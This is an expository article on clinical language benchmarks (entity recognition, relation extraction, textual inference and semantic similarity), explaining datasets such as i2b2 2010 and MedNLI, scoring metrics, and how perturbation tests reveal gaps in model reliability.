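# Clinical language benchmarks: what entity recognition, relation extraction, textual inference and semantic similarity show about model reliability

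## The four tasks, their scores and what reliability means

Clinical language benchmarks are collections of medical text with answers from human experts. Researchers use them to measure how well a program reads hospital notes, discharge summaries and reports. This writing is quite different from the English of newspapers and websites. *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (Romanov and Shivade, 2018) mentions its abbreviations, misspellings and inconsistent punctuation. Much of it makes sense only to a reader with medical training.

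Four tasks recur in clinical language benchmarks. In named entity recognition, the model marks text that names things of given types, such as medical problems, tests and treatments. In relation extraction, it decides which relation, if any, the text states between two marked terms. In textual inference, often called natural language inference, it decides whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. In semantic similarity, it rates how close two sentences are in meaning, here from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent).

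Entity recognition and relation extraction help turn free text into records that a computer can search. Clinical notes grow longer when doctors copy and paste, and a program that measures semantic similarity could trim them by recognising near-duplicate sentences. In *MedSTS*, Wang, Afzal and colleagues (2018) give this as a reason for building their dataset of sentence pairs.

### What each task asks

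Take an invented line from a hospital note:

> Chest X-ray showed pneumonia, and the team continued ceftriaxone.

In named entity recognition, a system finds spans, which are stretches of text with a definite start and end, and labels each with a type. In i2b2 2010, a dataset of notes from American hospitals, "chest X-ray" is a test, "pneumonia" is a problem and "ceftriaxone", an antibiotic, is a treatment. Other datasets use other types. Deciding whether the patient really has pneumonia is a separate task, which in i2b2 2010 means giving each problem a status such as present, absent or possible. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 87 clinical-text tasks for language models, also keeps the two tasks separate.

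In relation extraction, the system takes two marked terms and picks a label for their relation from a fixed list. For "ceftriaxone" and "pneumonia", the i2b2 label that fits best is that the treatment was given for the problem, with no outcome stated. For "Chest X-ray" and "pneumonia", the label is that the test revealed the problem. "Chest X-ray" and "ceftriaxone" get no label because the i2b2 list has no relation between a test and a treatment.

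In textual inference, a system judges whether a statement, called the hypothesis, follows from a given text, called the premise. With the X-ray sentence as the premise, "The X-ray found an infection in the lungs" follows, so the label is entailment. "The patient has a fever" may well be true, but the premise neither confirms it nor rules it out, so the label is neutral. "The patient is receiving no antibiotics" is a contradiction. To label the first and last correctly, a system must know that pneumonia is a lung infection and that ceftriaxone is an antibiotic, neither of which the sentence states.

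For semantic similarity, the second sentence might be "Chest film showed pneumonia, and the team continued antibiotics." Wang and colleagues had raters score each pair from 0 to 5. A 5 means the two sentences are equivalent, a 4 means unimportant details differ, and a 3 means important information differs or is missing. A 2 means they share some details, a 1 means they share only a topic, and a 0 means they have nothing in common. A 4 seems right for this pair, though a rater who thinks it matters which antibiotic the patient got could defend a 3. Wang and colleagues used the average of two experts' ratings as the correct answer, so if one expert gave a 4 and the other a 3, the correct answer would be 3.5.

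### Scores and chance levels

Accuracy is the share of items that a system gets right. It suits inference, where each item has exactly one label. Romanov and Shivade's inference dataset, MedNLI, has 1,422 test pairs, so a system that labels 1,194 of them correctly has an accuracy of 84.0%.

That number is hard to interpret without the score for guessing. Romanov and Shivade had clinicians write three hypotheses for every premise: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The three labels are therefore equally common, so random guessing would get about 474 of the 1,422 pairs right, or 33%, and so would answering "neutral" every time.

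Accuracy works badly for finding entities. Most words in a note name nothing of interest, so a system that marked nothing would be right about most of them. Researchers use precision and recall here. Precision is the share of a system's outputs that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that it found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

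Suppose a system reads the pneumonia sentence and returns two spans, "X-ray" as a test and "pneumonia" as a problem. It has missed ceftriaxone and cut "Chest" off the first span. Peng, Yan and Lu (2019), in *Transfer Learning in Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, score strictly, counting a span with a wrong boundary as wrong. One of the two outputs is then right (precision 1/2), the system has found one of the three answers (recall 1/3), and F1 is 0.40. Had the system kept "Chest", a word that a doctor would not miss much, precision would be 1, recall 2/3 and F1 0.80.

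F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A system that marked everything would have high recall but very low precision, so its F1 would be low. F1 has no fixed chance level like the 33% for MedNLI, but a system that picked random spans in a long note would almost never match the experts' spans and would score close to 0.

When a task has several classes, as relation extraction does, there are two common ways to compute an overall F1. Micro F1 pools all the decisions, so the common classes dominate, and a system that never finds the rare relations can still have a respectable score. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes, so a rare relation counts as much as a frequent one.

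Similarity ratings are numbers, and the usual score for them is the Pearson correlation, a measure from −1 to 1 of how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. If the experts' ratings are x and the system's are y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The top line is large when the system rates a pair above its own average wherever the experts rate it above theirs. Random ratings have a correlation near 0 with the experts', but comparing spelling alone can produce a much higher one. Wang and colleagues compared 1,068 sentence pairs by Levenshtein distance, the number of single letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other. This measure had a correlation of 0.68 with the experts' ratings, even though it doesn't take meaning into account.

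Some kinds of error also don't lower a Pearson correlation. If the experts rate four pairs 0, 2, 3 and 4 and a system rates them 1, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every rating is a point too high and the accuracy is 0%. In *BRIDGE*, Wu and colleagues treat the MedSTS ratings as six separate labels and use accuracy as their main score, with guessing expected to score about 17%. Their results therefore can't be compared with Pearson correlations for the same dataset.

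### How a model produces an answer

One of the two kinds of model used in research on these tasks is the fine-tuned model, which is a pretrained model (one that has already learned general patterns of language from a large amount of unlabelled text) trained further on labelled examples of one task. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, and adapted it slightly for each task. To find entities, their model tags each word as the beginning of a span, inside one or outside any. In "Chest X-ray showed", for example, "Chest" is a beginning, "X-ray" is inside and "showed" is outside. For relations, they replaced the two terms with placeholders for their types, so that the model classifies a sentence of the form "TEST showed PROBLEM". For similarity, they joined the two sentences into one sequence, from which the model computes a rating. BERT also takes an inference pair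 as one sequence. A model fine-tuned this way can give a wrong answer, but its answer always has the right form, so for inference it always outputs one of the three labels.

A prompted language model gets no training on the task. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, and a few-shot prompt adds a few solved examples (five in Wu and colleagues' evaluation). The model replies in ordinary text, so the instruction has to specify a format. For MedNLI, Wu and colleagues ask for the word "relation" followed by one of the three labels. In *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual evaluation of medical language models, the MedNLI prompt requires a single capital letter and no explanation. A script then extracts the answer, and the evaluators must choose how to score replies that break the format. Wu and colleagues substitute a random label in tasks with a fixed list of labels and count the reply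 as empty in entity tasks. A model that never followed the format would therefore score about 33% on MedNLI and 0 on finding entities.

The two kinds of model may also be doing different tasks with the same name. The fine-tuned BERT receives a sentence with the two terms already marked and only has to name the relation. In *BRIDGE*'s i2b2 relation task, the model receives a discharge summary and must find the problems, tests and treatments, then list every relation between them. If it misses a term, it also misses every relation involving that term.

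### The BLUE collection

Peng and colleagues put the four tasks side by side in 2019 in a collection called BLUE, for Biomedical Language Understanding Evaluation. They took ten existing datasets, six from the biomedical literature and four from clinical notes, and added a fifth task, sorting documents by topic. One reason for the collection was that earlier papers had tested their models on different datasets, or on slightly different versions of the same one, which made a fair comparison hard. The four clinical datasets happen to cover the four tasks:

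| Task | Dataset | Test items | Score | Best earlier system | Best BERT model in BLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity recognition | ShARe/CLEF | 5,195 mentions | F1 | 70.0 | 77.1 |
| Relation extraction | i2b2 2010 | 6,293 relations | F1 | 73.7 | 76.4 |
| Textual inference | MedNLI | 1,422 pairs | Accuracy | 73.5 | 84.0 |
| Semantic similarity | MedSTS | 318 pairs | Pearson × 100 | 83.6 | 84.8 |

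The smaller of two sizes of BERT, with extra pretraining on research abstracts and hospital notes, had the best result in all four rows.

The scores in the last column are not comparable across tasks, so they don't show that the model was about as good at inference as at similarity, or worse at finding entities. On inference, the model's accuracy was 84.0, and guessing would score 33. On similarity, its correlation was 84.8. Guessing would score 0 there, but a comparison of spelling would score about 68. The F1 of 77.1 for entity recognition comes from strict matching, which gives no credit for a span that is slightly too short. Peng and colleagues average such scores into one total, which is convenient for ranking models on the same ten datasets but has no other clear meaning.

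They also expected models that did better across BLUE to handle other biomedical tasks "more robustly". That may be true, but the scores cannot show it because they all come from the datasets' unaltered text.

### Three meanings of reliability

Calling a model reliable can mean that it answers correctly on clean text (the benchmark's unedited items). It can also mean that the model's answer stays the same when the wording changes but the correct answer does not, or that its answer changes when the correct answer changes. Testing for the second and third meanings requires perturbations, which are deliberate changes to an input, made to see how the output responds. Label-preserving edits are perturbations that leave the correct answer the same, while label-changing edits alter it.

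A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether fine-tuned models could tell if two questions from Quora asked the same thing. BERT was 91.1% accurate and a related model, RoBERTa, was 91.3% accurate. When the researchers swapped two neighbouring letters in a question, BERT changed its answer in 18.2% of cases and RoBERTa in 12.0%. When they replaced a person's name in only one of the two questions, so that the pair could no longer be duplicates, BERT failed to give the new answer in 35.1% of cases and RoBERTa in 30.1%. The questions are in everyday English and the models are old, but these failures despite 91% accuracy are the reason for testing all three standards.

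Whether an edit preserves the label depends on the task. For example, adding "no" before "pneumonia" in an invented sentence produces "Chest X-ray showed no pneumonia, and the team continued ceftriaxone."

| Task | Correct answer before | Correct answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: "pneumonia" | Problem | Problem |
| Relation: X-ray and pneumonia | Test revealed problem | Depends on the definition |
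| Relation: ceftriaxone and pneumonia | Treatment given for problem | None stated |
| Inference: "The X-ray found an infection in the lungs" | Entailment | Contradiction |
| Similarity: "Chest film showed pneumonia, and the team continued antibiotics" | About 4 | Lower, perhaps 2 or 3 |

The edit leaves the span unchanged but reverses the inference, so a system that gives the same answer before and after it is right in the first row and badly wrong in the fourth. The answer in the second row depends on how the label is defined. In *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021) describe the i2b2 label as a test that reveals a problem, which would exclude an X-ray that finds no pneumonia. The instruction in *BRIDGE* applies the same label wherever the note mentions a test with a known outcome, including a negative one. For the last row,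 Wang and colleagues gave their raters a pair of heart examinations with different abnormal rhythms as an example of a 3. By that standard, reversing a diagnosis may lower the score by only a point or two out of five.

Whether an edit preserves the right answer also depends on the task. In *SemEval-2024 Task 2*, a competition on inference from clinical-trial reports, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024) added medical definitions to some of the hypotheses. A true definition unrelated to the premise doesn't change the inference label, and they count it as a label-preserving edit. But adding a definition of pneumonia to one sentence of a similarity pair makes the two sentences less alike, and in entity recognition the definition may add new spans to mark. Moradi and colleagues make the same point with verb tense. Changing present to past could alter the right answer to a question about the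 text, but it shouldn't affect a system that looks for names of diseases.

Jullien and colleagues give each meaning of reliability its own score. F1 on the original statements measures correctness on clean text. Consistency is the share of label-preserving edits after which the system gives the same answer as before, whether or not that answer was correct. Faithfulness is the share of label-changing edits after which the system changes its answer, counting only statements it originally got right. Neither consistency nor faithfulness is very informative alone: a program that answered "entailment" to everything would have a consistency of 1 and a faithfulness of 0, and a program that tossed a coin would score about 0.5 on both. A good F1 does not guarantee that the other scores are good either. Two entries in the competition had an F1 of 0.70, but one had a faithfulness of 0.87 and the other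 0.28.

The competition had only two labels, entailment and contradiction, so when an edit reversed the correct label, a model that had been right and changed its answer was right again. With three labels, a changed answer can still be wrong, so one has to check whether the new answer is correct. In an example from Moradi and colleagues, the MedNLI premise reports mild aortic stenosis, a narrowing, on an echocardiogram. They changed the hypothesis to say that the echo "did not show" a narrowing of the aorta. ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT with extra pretraining on hospital notes, had labeled the original pair correctly, but it labeled the edited pair neutral when the correct label was contradiction.

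*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) sets a still stricter test. Experts make small edits to a test item, most of which change the correct label, and a model gets credit only if it gets every item in the resulting group right. Across ten general datasets, performance was up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals. The experts worked without looking at any model's mistakes, whereas adversarial edits are found by searching for changes that make a particular model fail. Adversarial edits therefore give an idea of the worst case but little information about how often ordinary errors do harm. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that failing any test of this kind shows that a model is wrong somewhere near the original item, but passing cannot show that it is right everywhere near it, because nobody can write out all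 the possible edits.

Robustness, finally, is how little a system's performance falls when its inputs are perturbed. It is close to consistency, but a system can be robust without being consistent. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 items right. When typing errors are added, it gets ten of those wrong and, by luck, gets ten right that it had wrong before. Its score is still 80 and its robustness looks perfect, although it has changed its answer on at least twenty items. Moradi and colleagues report that perturbation lowered scores on all four tasks, by amounts that differed from one task to another.

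## Named entity recognition: finding problems, tests and treatments in notes

In 2010 the American research centre i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside) and the Department of Veterans Affairs ran a competition on hospital notes. One task, called the concept task, was to find every medical problem, treatment and test in a note. Researchers still use this task to compare systems.

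The notes came from Partners HealthCare and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. *Combining Contextualized Embeddings and Prior Knowledge for Clinical Named Entity Recognition* reports that there were originally 349 notes for training and 477 for testing. Most were discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. *Detecting concept mentions in biomedical text using hidden Markov model* lists 268 discharge summaries and 81 progress notes in the training set. The Pittsburgh notes are no longer available, which leaves 170 notes for training and 256 for testing. The remaining test notes contain 12,592 problems, 9,344 treatments and 9,225 tests, nearly twice as many entities as the remaining training notes.

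### What counts as an entity

In i2b2, a problem is an observation, by the patient or a clinician, about something in the patient's body or mind that seems abnormal or due to disease. Treatments and tests are defined by their purpose. A treatment is a procedure, intervention or substance meant to resolve a problem. A test is a procedure, panel or measurement meant to discover a problem, rule it out or learn more about it. Wu and colleagues include these definitions in their instructions to language models.

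The same procedure can therefore be a treatment in one note and a test in another. In an example from *A Concept Annotation System for Clinical Records* (2010), a bronchoalveolar lavage, in which a doctor washes part of the lung with fluid, is labeled a treatment. But doctors often do this to collect cells for diagnosis, in which case "test" would fit the definition better. The words "he had a bronchoalveolar lavage performed" don't show why it was done.

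Other rules fix where a span starts and stops. Annotators mark complete noun phrases and adjective phrases, including any article or possessive, so the span is "her diabetes", not "diabetes". They skip a term that only modifies another noun, such as "diabetes" in "the diabetes clinic". A phrase after the term belongs to the span if it names a body part, so "osteoarthritis of the knees" is one problem, but in "increasing dyspnea on exertion" the span stops after "dyspnea" (shortness of breath). Items joined by "and" usually get a span each, so "pancytopenia and vomiting", an example from *Precursor-induced conditional random fields*, contains two problems. In *Improving Large Language Models for Clinical Named Entity Recognition via Prompt Engineering*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) added rules of this kind to their prompts because the models' spans often differed from the experts' in grammatical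 form.

A doctor who had never seen these rules could recognise every entity in a note and still get many of the spans wrong.

### From tags to a score

The usual letters for word-by-word tags are B (beginning), I (inside) and O (outside). Here are the tags for part of the lavage sentence, in which CBC is a complete blood count:

| Word | Tag |
|---|---|
| he | O |
| had | O |
| a | B-treatment |
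| bronchoalveolar | I-treatment |
| lavage | I-treatment |
| performed | O |
| , | O |
| and | O |
| CBC | B-test |
| was | O |
| unremarkable | O |

A program then turns the tags into spans by starting a new span at every B and extending it through the I tags that follow. The B tag is needed to separate adjacent entities of the same type. If a doctor writes "fever chills" without a comma, tagging the words B and B marks two problems, while tagging them B and I marks one. In the usual form of this scheme, each word gets a single tag, so the tags cannot represent one entity inside another. That does little harm here, because *Detecting concept mentions in biomedical text using hidden Markov model* reports only eight overlapping annotations in the training set.

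Suppose a model tags "a" as O and "bronchoalveolar" as B-treatment. Nine of its eleven tags are right, but its span is missing the article. Exact matching, the strict rule used in BLUE, counts that span as wrong, so only one of the model's two spans is right and F1 is 0.50. Relaxed matching requires only the same type and some overlap, so both spans are right and F1 is 1.

Exact matching penalises a wrong boundary twice, which is easiest to see by writing F1 in terms of counts:

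F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct spans, FP the number of wrong spans in the output, and FN the number of true entities without a correct span. For example, a note might have ten true entities, nine of which a system marks exactly. If it marks the tenth with a wrong boundary, the error adds one to both FP and FN, so F1 is 18 / (18 + 1 + 1) = 0.90. If it leaves the tenth out, the error adds one only to FN, so F1 is 18 / (18 + 0 + 1) = 0.947.

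So the system scores higher by omitting the entity than by finding most of it. In this example, marking the tenth entity raises the expected F1 only if the system has at least a 47% chance of getting the boundary exactly right. Someone searching notes for a diagnosis would usually rather have the imperfect span. Under relaxed matching, F1 is 1 with the wrong boundary and 0.947 with the omission.

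HyperAI's *Clinical Concept Extraction On 2010 I2B2Va*, a table of published results, lists an exact F1 of 0.852 for the winning system from 2010, by de Bruijn and colleagues. *Recognizing clinical entities in hospital discharge summaries using Structural Support Vector Machines* reports a slightly better system, with an exact F1 of 0.858 and a relaxed F1 of 0.924. Nearly half of that system's shortfall from a perfect score disappears when boundaries don't have to match exactly. The gap between exact and relaxed scores can be far wider for a prompted model. In Hu and colleagues' test on synthetic discharge summaries, GPT-4 with five solved examples scored 0.593 exact and 0.861 relaxed.

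The highest score in HyperAI's list is 0.903, for a large BERT model with extra pretraining on hospital notes. That is about five points higher than de Bruijn and colleagues scored in 2010, but some of the difference may come from the change of notes. De Bruijn and colleagues competed on the original test set, while most current research, according to *NEAR* (2022), uses the 170 training notes and 256 test notes that remain.

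### EBM PICO marks trial abstracts

EBM PICO, another dataset often used to test entity recognition, contains about 5,000 abstracts of randomised trials, mainly on cardiovascular disease, cancer and autism, and no patient notes. Nye, Yang and colleagues (2018) built it to help doctors search the medical literature, and describe it in *A Corpus with Multi-Level Annotations of Patients, Interventions and Outcomes*. The entities are the people in the trial, the interventions (including whatever the researchers compared them with) and the outcomes they measured.

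These spans can be much longer than the ones in i2b2. One participant span, which gives the number of children in the trial, their diagnoses and their ages, is 20 words long. The average problem in the i2b2 training notes is about 2.4 words long, based on the totals in *Pooling annotated corpora for clinical concept extraction*. Longer spans are harder to match exactly. If a model tagged each word correctly 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get every word right in 96% of two-word spans but only 67% of 20-word spans.

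Researchers therefore often score EBM PICO by the word. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2020) averages three word-level F1 scores, for participants, interventions and outcomes. A model that finds 19 words of the 20-word span would have a word-level F1 of 0.97 on it and an exact F1 of 0. Readers can thus learn very little about which task a model does better from a score of 0.75 on EBM PICO and a score of 0.85 on i2b2.

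The labels are also less certain. Nye and colleagues paid crowd workers without medical training to mark the training abstracts, at least three workers to each, and combined their answers statistically. People with medical training marked the 200 test abstracts. Agreement between two medical students, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.71 on participants, 0.69 on interventions and 0.62 on outcomes. The combined crowd labels had word-level F1 scores of 0.70, 0.68 and 0.59 against the experts' labels, so a model trained on them learns partly from mistakes.

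The choice of which words to mark can matter more than how well annotators agree. *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025) criticises the annotation rules for leaving words such as "reduced" out of outcome spans. Under those rules, a system could get a perfect score for finding "blood pressure" without recording whether the drug lowered it.

Moradi and colleagues used EBM PICO as the entity task in their robustness experiments. Their entity results are therefore about noise in edited research prose, although the paper's title refers to clinical text.

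### Edits that move the answer

Perturbing the text in an entity recognition task can invalidate the answer key, because the key records each entity by its position. In "he had a bronchoalveolar lavage performed", the treatment, "a bronchoalveolar lavage", is words 3 to 5. If "had" is deleted, the treatment becomes words 2 to 4, but the old key would now mark "bronchoalveolar lavage performed" as the correct span. A system that identified the treatment perfectly would be scored as wrong, as would its correct answers for every later entity in the sentence. The measured loss would come from the outdated key rather than from the model's performance.

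Researchers who insert or delete words therefore have to realign the spans, moving each one to its new position. They also have to do this when they abbreviate phrases. For example, Moradi and colleagues replace "shortness of breath" with "SOB", which turns three words into one. Swapping two letters within a word doesn't change the positions.

Realigning the labels is simple arithmetic when the edit is outside an entity, but an edit inside one may require somebody to decide what the right answer now is. When Moradi and colleagues delete "acutely" from "acutely short of breath", the span can shrink. When they repeat a word and produce "seizure seizure activity", one annotator might include the extra word and another leave it out, but exact matching accepts only one answer. Deleting "breath" from "short of breath" might leave no recognisable problem.

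Moradi and colleagues hand-checked the results of four kinds of edit, including word deletion, and corrected labels that no longer fitted. They did not hand-check edits involving repeated words or abbreviations, and they don't describe moving the entity spans to match the edited text. Their code may well do this, but if it doesn't, some of the drop in performance they measured on entity recognition is spurious.

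Even with a correct answer key, an error inside an entity tests something different from an error beside it. In "Chest X-ray showed pnuemonia", the entity itself is misspelled, and the model has to recognise the misspelled word as a problem and mark all of it. "Chest X-ray shwoed pneumonia" has an error only in the context. Context matters most for terms like "lavage", whose type depends on the rest of the note.

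In the i2b2 training notes, 10.9% of words are part of a problem's name, according to *Pooling annotated corpora for clinical concept extraction*. A typing error in a randomly chosen word would therefore fall in a problem's name only about one time in nine. The average loss in performance over such errors could be small even if the model failed nearly every time the error was in a problem's name. It would be more informative to report results separately for errors inside and outside these names.

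### From a span to a vocabulary entry

Doctors may write that a patient is febrile, has pyrexia or is running a fever, and a database needs one code for all three. Entity recognition only marks these phrases in the text. Choosing the code is a separate step called linking, or normalisation.

Agrawal, O'Connell and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Benchmarking for Machine Learning of Clinical Entity Extraction*, examined the ten best systems from a 2019 competition on linking. The organisers used 100 discharge summaries from i2b2 2010, half for training and half for testing. They gave the systems the correct spans, so recognition errors could not affect the results. The systems had to link each span to an entry in one of two standard vocabularies, SNOMED CT for general clinical concepts or RxNorm for drugs.

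| Test spans | Number | Highest accuracy of any system |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,925 | 85.2% |
| 100 most common concepts | 1,891 | 95.3% |
| Concepts unseen in training | 2,067 | 69.3% |
| Text that more often means another concept | 114 | 7.0% |

The unseen concepts make up 30% of the test spans. The last row covers few examples, but it shows how a system can score well without using context. In the training notes, "pt" appears as an entity 17 times. It means prothrombin time (a blood-clotting test) 15 times, physical therapy once and a pulse at the ankle once. A program that always chose prothrombin time would be right in 88% of these cases.

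Some of the errors are fairly trivial. All the systems linked "tube feeds" to a tube-feeding diet, when the answer key had the tube feeding of a patient. The vocabularies contain many near-duplicates like these, so 69.3% probably makes the systems look somewhat worse than they were. On the other hand, real systems don't receive the correct spans. Agrawal and colleagues also ran two widely used programs, MetaMap and cTAKES, which had to find the spans themselves and had no training on this dataset. MetaMap linked 59.0% correctly and cTAKES 47.1%. One mistake was finding only "breast" in "breast on the left side", which led to the code for a breast with no side given.

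These figures describe systems from 2019. Li, Chen and colleagues later tested recognition on notes from sources the models had not seen in training (*Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, 2026). BERT models fine-tuned at a single site averaged an exact F1 of only 0.678 on one set of these notes. The models did not have to choose vocabulary entries, so the result cannot show whether the gap between common and unseen concepts has closed.

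### The mistakes behind an F1

Two systems with the same F1 can make quite different mistakes. Given 100 true entities, one system might find them all but cut ten spans a word short, for an exact-match F1 of 0.90. Another might mark 82 perfectly and miss the other 18, and its F1 would also be 0.90. The first would be much more useful for finding patients with a given disease.

Li and colleagues read and categorized 200 randomly chosen errors from a model trained with Fed-MedLoRA, a method that lets hospitals train a shared model without exchanging their notes. The model, Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-8B, was identifying problems, treatments, tests and drugs in four sets of notes. Some errors belong to more than one category, so the counts add up to more than 200.

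| Error | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong boundary | 90 | "His urine" and "serum tox screens" marked as one test |
| Missed entity | 72 | "Airway protection", a treatment, left unmarked |
| Wrong type | 34 | "BLOOD ASA", a blood test for aspirin, marked as a drug |
| Entity where there is none | 18 | "Thoracic" in "thoracic inlet" marked as a test |
| Wrong boundary and type | 16 | "Q waves" marked as a problem, when the test was "evolution of Q waves" |
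| Mistake in the answer key | 9 | "Known Allergies to Drugs" marked as a single problem |
| Entity split or merged | 5 | "The nasogastric tube" marked as two entities |

Nearly half of the errors involve boundaries, and the weight exact F1 gives them has little to do with their consequences. Merging the urine and serum screens counts as three errors, one wrong span and two missed entities. Labeling the aspirin test as a drug counts as two, one wrong span and one missed entity. But a reader can still see from the merged span that the patient had both screens, while the aspirin mistake could put a drug on the record of a patient whose blood test for it was negative.

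Relaxed matching works better for this pair, since it accepts the merged span and still counts the wrong type as an error. But it would also accept "breast" for "breast on the left side", where the missing words identify which breast. It makes sense to report both scores, along with separate counts of missed entities and wrong types. On notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, Fed-MedLoRA scored 0.847 with exact matching and 0.942 with relaxed matching, which suggests that many of its errors were in the span boundaries.

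Because the answer key contains nine mistakes, a perfect score isn't always the right target. Agrawal and colleagues had two people annotate notes under revised rules and compared their spans by Jaccard similarity, the number of annotations both made divided by the number either made. The similarity was 0.73, which is equivalent to an F1 of about 0.84 when one annotator is scored against the other. This disagreement makes small differences between the top systems harder to interpret, but 0.84 is not a ceiling for the i2b2 task, because the revised rules covered more kinds of concept than i2b2's.

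### Present, denied or suspected

The most serious omission from the concept task is whether the patient has the problem. A system gets full credit for marking "pneumonia" in "pneumonia", "no pneumonia" and "possible pneumonia" alike. A separate task, assertion classification, covers the distinction. *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives* describes this task as giving each problem one of six statuses: present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical or not associated with the patient. Conditional problems occur only in certain circumstances, such as shortness of breath on climbing stairs. A mother's breast cancer is an example of a problem not associated with the patient.

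Medical notes often mention problems the patient doesn't have, because doctors write down what they have ruled out. Li and colleagues also treat negation as a separate relation, and their test notes from UT Physicians contain 1,876 negations and 3,450 problems. If most of the negations apply to problems, as they probably do, a program that added every problem it found to the patient's record would be wrong about half the time on these notes, even with an entity F1 of 1. Expressions of uncertainty are much rarer. The same notes contain only 15, so a system could ignore them all and barely lower its pooled score for negation and uncertainty.

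*NEAR* points out that the 2010 data have no status labels for treatments and tests, so the drug gets the same entity label in "started ceftriaxone" and "refused ceftriaxone". The 2012 i2b2 competition extended the labels for negation and certainty to every kind of entity it covered.

The concept task also excludes normal test results. In the lavage sentence, only "CBC" counts as an entity, not "unremarkable", so a system with a perfect score would record that the patient had a blood count but not that it was normal. Agrawal and colleagues' own rules have annotators mark normal findings as well.

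## Relation extraction: deciding how two mentions are connected

A list of the problems, tests and treatments in a note doesn't show which drug was given for which problem, or whether a drug caused a problem. The relation task of the 2010 i2b2 competition was to recover these connections. According to *Knowledge-rich temporal relation identification and classification in clinical notes*, the annotators did not mark relations between mentions in different sentences. If a note reads "He developed a rash. We stopped the penicillin," the annotations would not link the rash to the penicillin, although a reader would see the connection.

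### The eight relations

Five of the relations connect a treatment to a problem, two connect a test to a problem, and one connects two problems. In *Ensemble-Based Medical Relation Classification*, D'Souza and Ng (2014) counted every pair in the 426 notes that researchers can still obtain. The examples below are also theirs, though a few are shortened.

| Relation | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
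| Treatment improves problem | Her pain resolved after surgery | 203 |
| Treatment worsens problem | Treated with Zofran with no relief | 133 |
| Treatment causes problem | Transdermal nitroglycerin caused headache | 526 |
| Treatment given for problem | Start on Decadron to prevent swelling | 2,613 |
| Treatment not given because of problem | His Avandia was discontinued secondary to the side effect profile | 174 |
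| Test reveals problem | A postoperative MRI revealed no remarkable findings | 3,051 |
| Test done to investigate problem | An ultrasound was done to rule out cholestasis | 504 |
| Problem indicates another problem | Fixed inferior defect indicative of scar | 2,202 |

The label names are rather loose. In the examples, the nausea drug Zofran is labelled "worsens" although it had no effect, and the MRI is labelled "reveals" although it found nothing remarkable. The MRI example supports *BRIDGE*'s broader definition of "reveals", which includes negative results, over the narrower one given by Moradi and colleagues. Using these relations to find patients with a disease would also return patients whose tests were clear.

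Three relation types (test reveals problem, treatment given for problem, and problem indicates another problem) make up 84% of the 9,406 relations in the table. The usual score for the task is micro F1. A system that identified these three types perfectly and never output the other five would have a micro F1 of 0.91, although it would miss every case of a treatment causing a problem. Its macro F1 would be only 0.38. Real models show a similar gap. In *REflex* (Chauhan, McDermott and Szolovits, 2019), a neural network trained on the i2b2 notes had a micro F1 of 0.598 and a macro F1 of 0.364.

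### Pairs with no relation

Most pairs of terms in a sentence are unrelated. D'Souza and Ng counted 19,929 unrelated pairs, 68% of the total. Many of them probably come from lists, because a sentence that names eight problems contains 28 pairs of problems, and often none of the eight problems indicates another. Only 15% of the problem–problem pairs in the notes have a relation, compared with 45% of treatment–problem pairs and 55% of test–problem pairs.

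A system can mark a pair as unrelated, but the i2b2 scoring gives no direct credit for doing so correctly. Assigning one of the eight relation labels to an unrelated pair is a false positive, which lowers precision. Marking a related pair as unrelated misses a relation, which lowers recall. Assigning the wrong relation label to a related pair lowers both precision and recall.

F1 therefore depends on how many unrelated pairs the test contains. Suppose a system labels 80 of 100 related pairs correctly and labels the other 20 as unrelated. It also wrongly labels one in ten unrelated pairs as related.

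| Unrelated pairs in the test | False positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.89 |
| 212 (the i2b2 proportion) | 21 | 0.80 |
| 424 | 42 | 0.72 |

The system is equally good in all three rows. This makes it hard to compare scores between datasets, and sometimes even within one. Chauhan and colleagues could not tell whether the best published result on a dataset of drug interactions was comparable with theirs, because some unrelated pairs had been filtered out and the paper did not make clear whether the test data had been filtered too.

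Some of the false positives are also debatable. D'Souza and Ng's best system gave the label "test reveals problem" to 34% of the unrelated test–problem pairs. One of these pairs comes from a sentence in which a radiograph shows a granular pattern in the lungs that is consistent with surfactant deficiency, a lack of the substance that keeps a baby's lungs open. In the answer key, the radiograph reveals the pattern and the pattern indicates the deficiency, but the radiograph and the deficiency are unrelated. The system connected the radiograph directly to the deficiency, as a doctor might well do.

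### Marked terms and unmarked text

In the i2b2 relation task, systems receive the correct terms and their types. *A Benchmark for End-to-End Zero-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with LLMs* (Brokman, Ai and colleagues, 2025) calls this "relation classification" and reserves "relation extraction" for the harder task in which the system must also find the terms. Many papers use "relation extraction" for both. The harder task is often called "end-to-end extraction".

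The sentence from the first section, "Chest X-ray showed pneumonia, and the team continued ceftriaxone," has two relations. The X-ray revealed the pneumonia, and the ceftriaxone was given for it. Suppose a system always chooses the right relation for any two terms it has, and scoring requires exact spans.

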